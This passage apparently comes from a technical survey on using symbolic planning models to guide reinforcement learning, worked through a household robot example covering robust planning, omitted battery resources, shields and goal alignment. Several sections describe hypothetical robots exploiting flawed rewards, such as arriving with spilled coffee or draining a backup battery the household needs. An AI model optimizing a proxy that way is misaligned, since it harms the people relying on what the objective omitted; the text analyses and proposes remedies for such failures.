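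Subtasks enforce the needless condition more strictly. Under the method of Lee and colleagues, for instance, the recharging subtask can start only where `has-key` is true. Suppose a corridor has the dock at cell 2, the robot at cell 4, the red key at cell 9 and the door at cell 10. The robot would reach the door in 2 + 7 + 1 = 10 moves if it recharged first, but it needs 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 if it takes the key first, as the condition requires. Training can optimize the route within each subtask but cannot change the order of the subtasks. If the needless condition is impossible to meet, the planner finds no plan, so there are no subtasks to learn.

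A reward machine built from plans can include the needless condition. If the goal is {`charged`}, every plan in the model picks up a key first. A machine that rewards only the completion of one of these plans gives nothing to a robot that goes straight to the dock, so the best policy under this machine fetches the key. The robot still ends up charged, but it has learned a stricter task than the user intended.

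The missing delete effect for `door-open` is harmless in the original task because no later step needs the door. Suppose the robot must also bring a book back from the far room. The plan has it walk straight out, but the door is shut. A potential gives no reward for reopening the door, so the robot has to discover that step without guidance. With subtasks, execution monitoring handles this error well. The previous subtask has stopped, so the monitor can detect that `door-open` is false, and it sends the robot back to the `open_door` step. The task continues if the robot still has the red key and the lock works from inside.

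Other facts cannot be made true again once they are lost. Guan and colleagues built a platform game in which a ladder breaks after one use and a tube allows travel only downwards, so the player has to go down the tube and save the ladder for the way up. Their model has no fluent for the state of the ladder. Suppose a model had one and included the tube, but did not delete `ladder-intact` after the player climbs down. A planner could then produce a plan that uses the ladder in both directions. An agent following this plan would be stranded at the bottom every time, however well it had learned each step.

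The reward machine for delivering coffee and mail is an example of the last cell. Once the robot has collected the coffee, no event takes the machine back to an earlier stage. If bumping into a wall could spill the coffee, the machine would still reward the robot for arriving at the office with an empty cup, so the robot could earn the full reward by taking a short route that spills it. A final-state goal of `delivered-coffee` would avoid this if the labelling function distinguishes a full cup from an empty one.

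### Marking the doubtful parts of a model

These consequences all assume that the user is confident in a wrong model, but users often know which parts of their model may be wrong, and a planner can use that knowledge. In 2007 Kambhampati called planning with such models "model-lite planning" and argued that many applications will never have a complete model. Garland and Lesh had already let users annotate doubtful actions in 2002, but their measures of risk were only loosely related to a plan's chance of success.

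Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, defined a more direct measure. Besides its known preconditions and effects, each action can have possible preconditions, possible add effects and possible delete effects. The user gives each of these a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real, and the default is ½. Settling every doubt one way or the other produces a completed model, so K doubts give 2ᴷ completed models. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completed models in which it reaches the goal:

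R(π) = Σ Pr(D), over all completed models D in which π succeeds

If the doubts are independent, Pr(D) is the product of one factor per doubt, which is the doubt's weight w if D includes the feature and 1 − w if it does not. If every weight is ½, R(π) is the share of completed models in which the plan works.

Doubt about an action's preconditions or effects differs from randomness in its outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a robot gripper that may be unable to lift heavy balls. If the gripper has this fault, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, so repeating the action does not improve the plan. Repetition would help if each attempt had an independent chance of success.

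Their worked example has two actions and three doubts, and its structure carries over to the household. The robot stands at the shut door with the yellow key, and the goal is `door-open`. The plan is `open_door` followed by `push_door`, and the user is unsure about three things:

- `open_door` may require the red key.
- `push_door` may open the door by itself, if the door is not really locked.
- `push_door` may drain the battery.

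The outcome also depends on the rule for false preconditions, which either has the robot skip the action and carry on or makes the whole plan fail.

| Completed model | Red key required | Pushing opens the door | Pushing drains the battery | Plan, if the robot carries on | Plan, if a failed action ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Succeeds | Fails |
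| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 8 | No | No | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If the models are weighted equally, the plan's robustness is 6/8 = 0.75 when the robot continues after a failed action and 4/8 = 0.5 when a failed action ends the plan. Uncertainty about the battery doubles the number of models but changes neither figure, because the battery is not part of the goal.

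Now suppose the user is 90% sure the door requires the red key. Models 1 and 2 then each have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and models 5 to 8 each have a probability of 0.025. Robustness falls to 2 × 0.225 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.55 if the robot carries on, and to 0.1 if it does not.

The assumption of independence can distort these figures. Suppose the user knows that exactly one of three keys fits but not which one. Trying all three is certain to work. But if the user marks each key separately, with a weight of one third, the calculated robustness is only 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70, because the completed models include some in which no key fits. Nguyen and colleagues say their approach could handle such dependence, but the method they present does not include it.

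### Finding robust plans

Computing robustness is hard because the number of possible completed models doubles with each uncertain precondition or effect. Twenty of these produce more than a million models. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) shows that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

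One way to find robust plans is to translate each doubt about the model into a hidden fact that never changes, then have an existing planner look for a sequence of actions with a high enough probability of success. In tests, this worked only on small problems. A planner called PISA searches for robust plans directly. In most of the domains tested, it found better plans in less time than an existing planner for incomplete models. An extension called CPISA also uses records of plans that worked in the past, which improves robustness and reduces the number of doubts the user has to mark.

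In one test of the translation method in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (Nguyen, 2014), robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to lift the containers, so using robots from k manufacturers gave a success probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan with a robustness of at least 0.3. For a robustness of at least 0.4, it took about nine minutes and found a 66-action plan that used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have given 0.51.

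In a second test, with satellites that take photographs, the planner failed to find a plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, even though one existed. The model had only five uncertain details, and so only 32 possible completed versions.

PISA avoids most of the exact counting by using bounds. A plan succeeds if it meets a set of constraints, for example, that an earlier step supplies a later step's precondition. Multiplying the probabilities of the constraints gives a lower bound on robustness, because in this setting learning that one constraint holds never makes another less likely. For an upper bound, PISA divides the constraints into independent groups, takes the least likely constraint in each, and multiplies those probabilities. It computes the exact robustness only when a plan's upper bound is higher than the robustness of the best plan so far.

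Guan and colleagues point out that this line of research does not consider reinforcement learning. But a robust plan is an ordinary sequence of actions, so a designer could turn it into a potential or a set of subtasks. Robust plans would be most useful for subtasks, where one impossible step can stop the robot permanently.

### Doubts that nobody can mark

Every possible precondition or effect has to be a fluent in the model, and every completed model uses the same fluents. For example, the user of the smaller household model, who knows nothing about the battery, might mark `door-ajar` as a doubtful effect of `pass_through_door`. The two-step plan reaches the goal in both completed models, so its robustness is 1. In the house, however, the robot never gets past the locked door. Even if someone unlocked it, none of the completed models could include the need to recharge.

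*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes this as the difference between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In one of its examples, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer to a person. The robot should apply a coolant first if the object is still hot, but its model has no fluent for temperature. Hot and cool objects therefore have the same symbolic state, and the best plan for both under this model is to deliver immediately. Marking doubts about the existing fluents would not produce a completed model in which the object burns someone.

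Sharma and colleagues note that if completed models can contain new fluents, there are infinitely many candidate models, because someone can always add another dummy fluent. There is also no obvious way to assign these models probabilities. They narrow the choice by looking for the smallest additions that would explain a human teacher's demonstrations. If the teacher applies coolant before delivery, and this step looks pointless under the robot's model, that is evidence of a missing condition. But if every object in the demonstrations had already cooled, the teacher would deliver each one directly, and the robot's model would appear complete.

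## Resources missing from the model

A user can correct a wrong precondition or effect by editing a line of the model, but there is no such line to edit when the model lacks a symbol for something the task depends on, such as battery charge. Every statement in the model may still be true. In the household task, `open_door` does open the door, but the fluent `door-open` is true both for a robot with enough charge to go on and for one that is about to stop just beyond the doorway. A planner treats these as one state and predicts that the same actions will work in both.

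Guan and colleagues point out that a robot that learns one step at a time will skip the dock and take the key straight to the door, because that is the simplest way to open it. They give no distances for the house, so the figures below are illustrative.

### A short route to a flat battery

Suppose a full charge lasts 20 steps and the robot starts fully charged. The key is 6 steps away, the door is 8 steps beyond the key, and the green cell is 8 steps beyond the door. The robot can also go from the key to the door by way of the charging dock. That route takes 7 steps to the dock and 6 more to the door, which is 5 steps longer than going directly. Docking uses a little power, so the robot must reach the dock with at least one unit of charge.

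| Point on the route | Direct: step | Direct: charge left | Via the dock: step | Via the dock: charge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Key | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Dock | – | – | 13 | 7, then 20 |
| Door opens | 14 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| Green cell | Never | – | 27 | 6 |

On the direct route, the robot stops two steps short of the green cell. By the time it has opened the door, it cannot turn back either, because it would reach the dock with no charge left.

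A designer might create a subtask that gives a reward of 1 and ends when `door-open` becomes true. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.869 for the direct route and 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.826 for the route via the dock. The robot therefore learns the direct route, which fails, because the subtask ends before what happens next can affect the return, as in the example of the two coffee machines.

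For a learner rewarded only at the green cell, the direct route is worth 0 and the dock route is worth 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.762. These values are the same whether the reward comes from the environment or from the model's goal, because a stranded robot never makes `at-destination` true. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it rewards the robot for opening the door, which happens five steps sooner on the direct route, so the robot may favor that route early in training.

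### Charge that the robot can sense and charge that it cannot

The door subtask goes wrong even if the robot has a perfect battery gauge. The reading is then part of the detailed state, and the robot's Q-table has separate entries for standing at the open door with 14 units and with 6. But the subtask gives the same reward in both cases, so the robot has no reason to act on the reading.

A learner rewarded for the whole task does have a reason to take the dock route. At the door, its estimated value of continuing is 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923 with 14 units of charge and 0 with 6. Q-learning propagates this difference back to the key, where the dock route is worth 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.810 and the direct route is worth 0. The symbolic model still lacks a battery, but the learner can compensate because its own state includes the charge.

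Without a gauge, the detail is missing from the learner's state as well. The table then has only one entry for going on from the open door. Suppose half of the robot's practice runs arrive via the dock. The entry settles at about the average of 0.923 and 0, which is 0.461. At the key, Q-learning values the two routes as follows:

- Direct: 0.99⁸ × 0.461 ≈ 0.426
- Via the dock: 0.99¹³ × 0.461 ≈ 0.405

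The direct route gets the higher value although it has never succeeded. A different mix of practice runs would change both values but would never make the dock route's value higher, because both routes lead to the same entry and the direct one reaches it sooner. Q-learning's convergence guarantee does not apply here, since it assumes the state contains everything that affects the outcome of a move.

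The task is still possible without a gauge. A method that averages the total reward of complete runs would find 0 for the direct route from the key and 0.810 for the other, and would choose correctly. The robot could also count its steps since it last recharged and treat the count as part of its state. This works only if the robot knows how much charge it started with and uses about the same amount at each step.

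### Dead ends and worthwhile gambles

A flat battery is a dead end if nobody rescues the robot, so no policy is sure to reach the goal from every state. The theorems that Illanes and colleagues prove for the cost setting and for the discounted goal reward assume that such a policy exists, so they do not apply here, even if the robot always visits the dock and never runs out of charge.

Illanes and colleagues define the optimal policy as the one with the highest sum of values over all states. In the cost setting, where every move carries a penalty and there is no discounting, the stranded state contributes minus infinity to that sum under every policy, so all policies tie, including one that never leaves the starting cell. A designer can avoid this by comparing policies only from the starting state, provided that at least one of them is certain to succeed from there.

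With a discounted goal reward, the stranded state contributes zero and the comparison still works. If each step always uses one unit, the best policy goes via the dock. The difficulty comes when consumption varies. Suppose the direct route now reaches the green cell with probability p, after 22 steps, and the dock route always reaches it after 27. The direct route is worth p × γ²² and the dock route γ²⁷, so the robot prefers the direct route whenever

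p > γ⁵

| γ | The robot gambles if p is above | Highest risk of stranding it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 4.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

This behaviour is correct under the reward, and would be even if the robot knew everything about its battery. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so the robot accepts a chance of failure to save five steps. A longer detour makes it accept more risk. If the dock added 50 steps instead of 5, the threshold at γ = 0.99 would fall to 0.605. In the maximum-probability setting, by contrast, the robot would always choose the dock here.

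The designer can penalise the robot for running out, but whatever the penalty, some small risk of running out remains worth taking. If γ = 0.99 and a robot that runs out does so at about step 20, the penalty has to be roughly 0.6 to make the dock route better when p = 0.97, about 4 when p = 0.99, and about 47 when p = 0.999.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some experimental support for this concern. It compares agents that can take any action with agents whose dangerous actions are blocked. The unrestricted agents were generally less safe, despite a strong penalty for harm. The paper attributes this to frequent positive rewards outweighing the bad outcomes in Q-learning's estimates.

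### Resources that only people need

A robot that runs out of battery can't finish its task and misses the reward, and a learner with a suitable state can learn from this. Other resources matter to people but don't affect whether the robot can finish the task.

Suppose the house has a second dock that adds only 2 steps to the direct route but draws on a backup battery that the household keeps for power cuts. A trip through this dock takes 24 steps and is worth 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.786, against 0.762 for the ordinary dock, so the robot learns to use the backup. It receives the full reward however little charge is left for the household. An environment reward has the same problem as a goal-defined one unless someone has included the backup battery in it.

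A gauge on the backup battery would not be enough either. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation with language-model agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Their agents had no symbolic planning model, but they could observe a resource that the ordinary reward ignored. In the main environment, AppWorld, an agent carries out requests by writing Python over many turns. The researchers gave it a budget of steps, tokens or calls to other programs, and told it at every turn how much remained.

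Before any extra training, the larger of the two models completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only success helped, but the agents still often exceeded the budget, and their resource use changed little with the stated limit. Agents that also lost reward for exceeding the budget learned to use less. When steps were limited, these agents made about 1.9 program calls per step under a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 under a budget of 32, while the agents trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget.

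The form of the penalty mattered too. Lamb and colleagues measured how far each method fell short, on average, of the best method at each budget:

| What happens when the agent overspends in training | Average shortfall in success within budget |
|---|---|
| The run continues but earns nothing | 3.3 percentage points |
| The run continues and earns −1 | 6.0 percentage points |
| The run stops at the limit | 7.6 percentage points |

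Agents trained with the reward of −1 generally stayed within budget most often, but they lost some successes as a result. Stopping the run is most like a real battery running out, and it did worst of these three methods. Lamb and colleagues note that it removes everything after the limit from the training data, while the other methods let the agent learn from going over budget. They used the same random seed for every method in a setting, so the smaller differences may not replicate. The difference between rewarding success alone and using the better budget rewards is more convincing, because it appeared across several resources and both model sizes.

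### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving out something people value is certain to do harm. Their model describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each of which people want more of. It has four further parts:

- U(s) is people's utility. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- C(s) ≤ 0 defines the feasible states. C is also continuous and strictly increasing, so having more of everything eventually becomes impossible.
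- bᵢ is the lowest level that attribute i can reach.
- Ũ is the proxy, the objective given to the robot. It depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

The robot changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, and increases Ũ towards the highest value it can reach. Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed capacity to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise Ũ, so the process would not have settled.

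Reaching a minimum does not necessarily cause a severe loss of utility, and the second theorem gives the conditions under which it does. Suppose the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u, which here means closed and bounded. Then for any omitted attribute and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility to that level or below, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise without such a loss.

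To illustrate the conditions, let x be how tidy the robot keeps the house and y the charge in the backup battery, both measured from some reference level. Tidying uses charge, so x + y ≤ 0, and people's utility is U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. The proxy is x alone.

| Tidiness x | Backup charge y | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32.03 |

Tidying helps at first, because the house is untidy and the battery nearly full. After the second row, each unit of charge matters more to people than the tidiness gained by using it. People end up no worse off than they began if the battery is empty at y = −2, but they lose a great deal if it can fall to −5. The compactness condition rules out cases in which the robot could trade charge for tidiness forever without harming people. U = x + y is one such case, because a unit of tidiness always makes up for a lost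 unit of charge.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, maximizing it gives about 7.07 for each of those and 0 for the others, so utility falls to about 14.1. The loss is limited because reducing an attribute below zero uses up capacity under this constraint instead of freeing it. The theorem requires a strictly increasing constraint, and this one is not strictly increasing below zero.

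### Does the theorem apply to a robot with a goal?

The theorem does not apply directly to a symbolic goal, because it requires a strictly increasing proxy and a goal such as `at-destination` is either achieved or not. Once the robot is in the green cell, taking more from the backup battery cannot further satisfy the goal, so the argument behind the first theorem fails. The robot has no reason to either empty the battery or conserve it.

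Part of the argument applies again with discounting. Faster deliveries now earn more reward, so the robot will use as much backup charge as it takes to save a step. An agent that maximises its probability of success will likewise use more charge if that makes success slightly more likely. But no route is shorter than 22 steps and no probability is higher than 1, so a single delivery can use only a limited amount of charge, though that may still be all the household has. The theorem fits better if the user asks for as many deliveries as possible, since the robot can then keep using more charge to earn more reward.

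The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) were more positive than negative, but according to the meta-review, reviewers also questioned how well the paper fits real cases and found some of its conditions hard to interpret. For symbolic goals, the result is most useful as a warning that telling a robot to increase a quantity without limit is riskier than giving it a goal it can finish.

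Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy agrees with people's utility while those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But this constraint may leave little room for improvement. In the tidying example, the robot could not tidy at all, because all the capacity is already in use. It is also hard to build a robot that leaves unlisted attributes unchanged.

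The other remedy is to let people change the proxy as conditions change. This cannot help if the robot may waste resources, since it could waste a lot of charge for a tiny gain in tidiness before anyone reacts. The only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so serves the proxy. People then choose the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one requires, and revise the choice before the robot has gone far. In the example, they would ask for tidiness until x and y are both 0, where the two matter equally, and then stop. This requires someone to watch the battery, which a user who has forgotten about it is unlikely to do. The paper also proves that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, but this requires the assumptions of both.

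### Writing the resource into the model

A user who knows about the battery can add it to the model as a fluent. The fuller household model has `charged`, which becomes true at the dock. This helps, but `charged` records only that the robot has recharged, not how much charge is left. It stays true even if the robot then wanders for 15 steps.

Numeric fluents solve this problem. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) describes planning models with functions for quantities such as distance and fuel level. Preconditions can test these quantities and effects can change them. In PDDL 2.1, the last stage of the household task could have the precondition `(>= (battery) 8)` and the effect `(decrease (battery) 8)`. The model predicts a charge of 6 after the direct route to the door, so the planner rejects that plan. On the route via the dock, the charge drops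 from 20 to 14 at the key and to 7 at the dock, where it returns to 20. It is then 14 at the door, which is enough for the last stage.

The same notation can express limits on other measurements. In *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025), the `grip` action requires the robot's distance from the object to be within a permitted range.

The designer can also use the number to fix the subtask, by ending it only when `door-open` is true and the charge is at least 8. Opening the door at step 14 then earns no reward, and the quickest way to succeed is to go via the dock and arrive at step 19. The labelling function must report the charge, so the robot needs a gauge or a reliable way to calculate the level.

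*Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025) presents TAPAS, a system in which language models revise a PDDL model to suit a new request. When users stated how much charge each action used and how much should remain at the end, TAPAS added a `battery_level` fluent and changed the actions to consume charge. It succeeded less often in one of the two domains, mainly because it assumed an initial charge instead of asking the user. The users in these tests also had to mention the battery, so a request from someone who did not know about it would not have prompted TAPAS to add it.

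A numeric fluent can be incorrect as well as missing. If the household model assumed that each step used 0.7 units, the direct route would appear to need only 15.4 of the 20 units, and the planner would again recommend it. This is an ordinary wrong effect, so the model at least makes a specific prediction that can be checked against the robot's gauge and corrected.

### Limits on consumption

Constrained reinforcement learning leaves the goal unchanged and sets a separate limit on some cost. In the usual version, the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost below a cap. A common training method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple while the agent exceeds the cap.

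A cap on expected total consumption is a poor way to protect a battery. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) points out that such a cap does not stop an agent from running out between two recharges. In the household example, suppose the cap is 20 units, the capacity of the battery. The direct route would satisfy the cap, because it uses exactly 20 units before the robot stops with an empty battery. The dock route uses 27 units and would break the cap, even though the robot recharges in time.

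A designer can instead cap the probability of running out. Suppose the cap is 1% and the direct route strands the robot 3% of the time. The robot can't take that route on every trip, but it can meet the cap exactly by choosing the route with probability 1/3 on each trip. If any stranding is unacceptable to the designer, the cap has to be zero.

Averages can also hide failures when one cap covers several budgets, because, as Lamb and colleagues note, an agent can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by underspending on the generous ones. Some of their methods therefore track overspending separately for each budget. They also include the remaining budget in what the agent observes, an idea taken from earlier work on budgeted MDPs.

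### Shields that block exhaustion

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that could lead to breaking a safety requirement. Ajdarów and colleagues designed one for agents that consume a resource and can replenish it only in certain places. Their agents may be unsure where they are, but always know how much of the resource they have. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable because such an agent should have a sensor for the resource, and an inexact sensor can report a cautious figure.

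The shield uses a threshold for each situation, which is the lowest resource level from which the agent can still be certain of reaching the goal without running out. It allows an action only if every possible outcome, however unlikely, leaves the agent at or above the threshold for the next situation.

In the household example, the threshold at the open door is 7 units. Going on to the green cell takes 8, but with 7 the robot could still return to the dock with one left. The direct route would bring the robot to the door with 6 units, but the shield intervenes well before that. Suppose the robot can get from the direct path to the dock only by going back through the key's location or on through the door. Three steps past the key, it has 11 units left and is 10 steps from the dock. One step further, it would have 10 units and could at best reach the dock with none left, so the shield blocks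 that step.

Ajdarów and colleagues tested the shield with an automated planner that chooses actions by simulating their consequences. Without the shield, the planner treated running out as a breakdown from which the goal was unreachable. Three of their seven test cases were:

| Task | Never ran out: shield | Never ran out: no shield | Reached goal: shield | Reached goal: no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
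| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 100% | 61% | 98% | 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 100% | 6% | 87% | 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 100% | 99% | 50% | 56% |

The underwater results show that treating resource exhaustion as a failure was not enough to make the planner avoid it. According to the paper, Manhattan has a quick route with a small risk of running out, and the planner took that route when it had no shield. This resembles the household gamble. But each figure comes from 100 runs, so a difference of one breakdown, or even of six percentage points in reaching the goal, could be chance.

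This kind of shield also restores the premise that the flat battery removed. It keeps the agent out of every state from which no safe route to the goal remains. From each remaining state, some policy is sure to reach the goal, so a discounted reward can no longer make a risky shortcut attractive. However, the shield does not make the agent go to the goal, and a robot that circles the dock forever would satisfy it.

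### What a shield's guarantee depends on

Thresholds come from a model of where each action leads and how much it consumes. Software can produce this model for a simulator. *MiniGridSafe*, the set of grid environments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generates it with a single command, and the user doesn't have to read it. The user still has to state the safety requirement, such as avoiding lava, and the model can include only what is in the simulator.

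An agent can also learn the model during training. In the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first update came after 1,000 episodes and usually changed the shield substantially. Before that, the optimistic versions treated almost every action as safe. A learned shield may therefore offer little protection early in training, when the agent has the least experience.

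Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address quantities whose values are unknown at the start in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. They observe that earlier shields of the type they build on need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. A train with speed v and deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 200 metres if it decelerates at 1 m/s², but 250 metres at 0.8 m/s². Their shield begins with cautious limits on how the train responds to its controls and relaxes them as measurements come in. However, an expert has to declare which quantities are unknown and write the equations in which they appear. The method can therefore estimate how weak the brakes are, because the equations include braking, but it can't estimate anything the expert left out.

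*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield is sound for a given safety requirement and a given grouping of detailed states. The proof requires all states in a group to have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. Grouping states by `door-open` without the charge breaks this condition, because some robots at an open door can reach the green cell and others cannot.

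Suppose the household shield does track the charge, but its model assumes that every step uses one unit. The floor beyond the door is carpeted, and each step there uses two. The shield approves the route via the dock, which brings the robot to the door with 14 units, because the model predicts that the rest of the journey will use 8. It needs 16, so the robot stops one step short of the green cell, even though the shield correctly enforced its threshold, which was too low for this house.

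A shield that tracks only the robot's own charge lets the robot use either dock, and the discounted reward is higher for the one that drains the backup battery. Without the shield, a robot that took the direct route would at least not have drained the backup. The shield forces the robot to recharge, so protecting its charge increases the demand on the backup battery, which the model omits.

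## Goals that omit what the user cares about

The household wants to keep its backup battery for power cuts, but the goal `at-destination` doesn't include this requirement. The user may have left it out because they thought the robot could only use the ordinary dock. If so, no route to the green cell would use the backup battery, and a condition to protect it would seem unnecessary.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that users' mistaken beliefs about what a robot can and will do are a basic cause of faulty goals. A user predicts what the robot would probably do for a given goal, based on what they think it can do, and picks a goal with good predicted results. Asking the user whether the goal is complete is unlikely to help. Someone who asks for tea won't think to add that it should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. But if the robot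 asks whether they would mind tea without water, they can easily answer.

### When a stated goal is misaligned

Let G_H be the facts in the stated goal, and G* the facts the user wants, including those left unsaid. The stated goal is misaligned if, in the robot's model, some sequence of actions from the initial state makes every fact in G_H true but not every fact in G*.

A single such sequence makes a goal misaligned, even if the robot would never choose it. A goal can also become misaligned without anyone editing it. If the robot could at first use only the ordinary dock, `at-destination` was aligned until someone gave the robot an adapter for the second dock. A goal that no plan can reach also counts as aligned under this definition, so an aligned goal does not guarantee that the user gets what they want.

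### Making tea with a ladder

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants good leaves and suggests a plan: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

The robot cannot follow this plan, but it can use the plan to find out what the user expects. The method assumes that the robot knows the user's model, and that the plan would achieve everything the user wants if that model were true. It has six steps:

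1. Check that the robot can achieve the stated goal. If it can't, stop.
2. Run the user's plan in the user's model, where climbing works, and list every fact that is true at the end. All the facts in G* must be on this list.
3. Look for a plan in the robot's own model that makes the whole list true. If there is one, carry it out without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, rank the unstated facts by how useful an answer about each would be.
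5. Ask whether the user needs the first fact. If so, keep it, and stop if the robot can't achieve all the required facts together. If not, drop it and look for a plan that achieves everything still on the list.
6. Repeat step 5 until the robot finds a plan or knows that none exists.

The list for the tea includes `ladder-used`, which the robot can't make true. Once the user says this doesn't matter, the robot can look for its own way to reach the good leaves, such as an extending arm. It doesn't need to ask about the quality of the leaves, because it keeps every fact the user has not ruled out. For the same reason, it may put the ladder by the cupboard without using it.

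The ranking relies partly on an estimate of how likely each fact is to belong to G*. If the user's plan is longer than the stated goal requires, a fact that explains the extra steps is probably one they care about. The estimate for a fact f is proportional to

e^(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

where C counts actions, π_H is the user's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the user's model for the stated goal plus f. A higher β means that the user plans more carefully. In a simplified version of the example, the user's plan has five actions, and tea from the poor leaves takes two. With β = 1, as in the experiments, the weights are:

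| Extra fact | Actions in π_f | Difference from the user's plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves used | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder used | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Water used | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The user certainly wants water, but it has the lowest weight because every plan for tea includes it, so it can't explain the extra steps. The low weight does no harm, since the weights affect only the order of the questions and water stays on the list.

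The ranking also favours facts the robot can't achieve, since a yes to one of these immediately shows that the task is impossible, so the question about the ladder should come early. In ten runs of the example, however, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and at most eight. If there were eight facts to ask about, a random order would reach the ladder after 4.5 questions on average, so the ranking made little difference here.

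### How hard the problem is and how many questions it takes

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that deciding whether a robot can solve such a problem with K questions is PSPACE-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

The proof converts an ordinary planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The user in this problem believes in a nonexistent action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal, and suggests a plan consisting of that action alone. The robot may ask as many questions as there are fluents, but it still has to find a real plan, which means solving the original planning problem. The result shows that goal alignment is at least as hard as planning, but not that the questions make it harder.

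The experiments used 25 problems from five standard planning domains. For each problem, the researchers removed one fact from the goal and, to represent an over-optimistic user, some preconditions and delete effects from the model. They compared the method with a baseline that asks about every unstated fact on the list.

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked nothing, although each had between 13 and 69 unstated facts. In eight of the other twelve, it asked more than 80% of the possible questions. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from step 3, in which the robot tries to achieve everything the user expects, and not from the ranking. That step works well when the robot can do most of what the user imagines. The longest average running time was about 35 seconds. The tests did not involve real users, who might suggest a plan that doesn't meet their own wishes or answer a question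 wrongly.

### From goals to rewards

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to rewards. It represents a user's expectations as limits on how often a policy visits certain states, with later visits discounted. States to avoid must have a frequency of zero, and states to visit must have a frequency above zero. A reward that looks sufficient to the user is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot's environment breaks one of these limits. This definition demands less than the one for goals because it ignores policies that break the limits but are not optimal.

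They also prove that sometimes no reward is right in both the user's model and the robot's. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the user has confused the two. Any reward that gives the right result in the user's model makes the robot press the unsafe switch. The example depends on the setup attaching rewards to actions and letting the robot take no actions after it reaches an end state. If the designer could reward arrival in the safe state, the robot would behave correctly in both models.

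The method for rewards resembles the one for goals, but it needs no suggested plan:

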